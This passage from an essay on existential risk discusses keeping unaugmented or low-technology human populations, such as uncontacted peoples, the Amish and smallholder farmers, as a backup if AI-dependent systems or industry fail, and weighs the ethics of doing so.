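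Jehn concludes that people who try to survive a collapse in an isolated commune will only earn "the privilege to starve slightly later", and recommends trade and cooperation between regions instead. That is good advice for saving as many lives as possible, but a backup is meant only to ensure that somebody survives. Several reserves that traded with one another could get some of the benefits of both cooperation and isolation, as long as each could survive alone.

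The unaugmented could also depend on AI without using it themselves. Suppose a farming community has no implants, but AI systems breed its seeds, control its irrigation and schedule its fuel deliveries. If those systems fail, the community could starve along with everyone else. The best way to find out whether a community could survive without AI is to test it. Hanson proposes isolating volunteers for long periods to see whether they can return to a simple, sustainable life. A reserve could start by going without outside supplies for one growing season.

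No single kind of backup population suits every disaster. Simple tools and local farms help when infrastructure fails, but a large industrial base is better when dust blocks the sun, because factories can be converted to make food. One population that farms with horses and another in an industrial country would protect against more disasters than two of the same kind.

### People who already live this way

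Almost everyone alive today is unaugmented, so humanity doesn't need to keep a reserve yet. If augmentation became nearly universal, those most likely to remain unaugmented would be isolated peoples and communities that limit technology for their own reasons.

Beckstead cites a 2014 estimate of more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples. They can live without modern machines, and most disasters would be unlikely to reach them all. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean attack outsiders who approach, and they seem to have come through the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Turchin and Green think the islanders might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared.

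But North Sentinel probably has fewer than 100 people, and if all uncontacted peoples together number about ten thousand, as one team in the 2022 tournament assumed, the average group is no larger than that. Most of the estimates above imply that such a group is too small, unless the groups could meet and intermarry. Uncontacted peoples also lack immunity to many common diseases. Even if they survived and kept the species going, they might never build an industrial civilisation, or want one.

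The Amish are skilled farmers and number in the hundreds of thousands, more than enough people by any of these estimates. But most descend from a small group of founders, and some inherited disorders are unusually common among them. They also buy manufactured goods, use hospitals and live almost entirely in North America. They would probably fare very well if brain implants failed, less well if industry collapsed, and no better than their neighbours in a pandemic.

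Small farmers in Africa and Asia are a much larger backup, since hundreds of millions of people there live on farms that use little machinery or fertiliser. But many of them farm this way because they are poor, and it would be wrong to keep them poor so that they could save the species later.

Using isolated peoples as insurance raises a similar problem. Turchin and Green point out that Arctic peoples who come to rely on rifles and motorboats may lose the skills they would need if the outside world collapsed, and suggest that it could be important to preserve those skills. Outsiders could pay people to teach the old skills, but they have no right to withhold rifles and motorboats. An uncontacted people can't agree to serve as a backup, because asking them would require contact, which could kill them.

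Whole countries might object too. Boyd and Wilson (2020) say in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* that researchers still need to find out how islanders feel about their nation being chosen as a refuge for humanity. The role could require them to close their borders to people fleeing a disaster, including their own relatives.

A reasonable limit is to do only what would be right even if these communities had no value as a backup. Protecting uncontacted peoples' land and keeping outsiders away would still be right, because it reduces their risk of disease and theft, but denying medicine or schooling to someone who asks for it would not.
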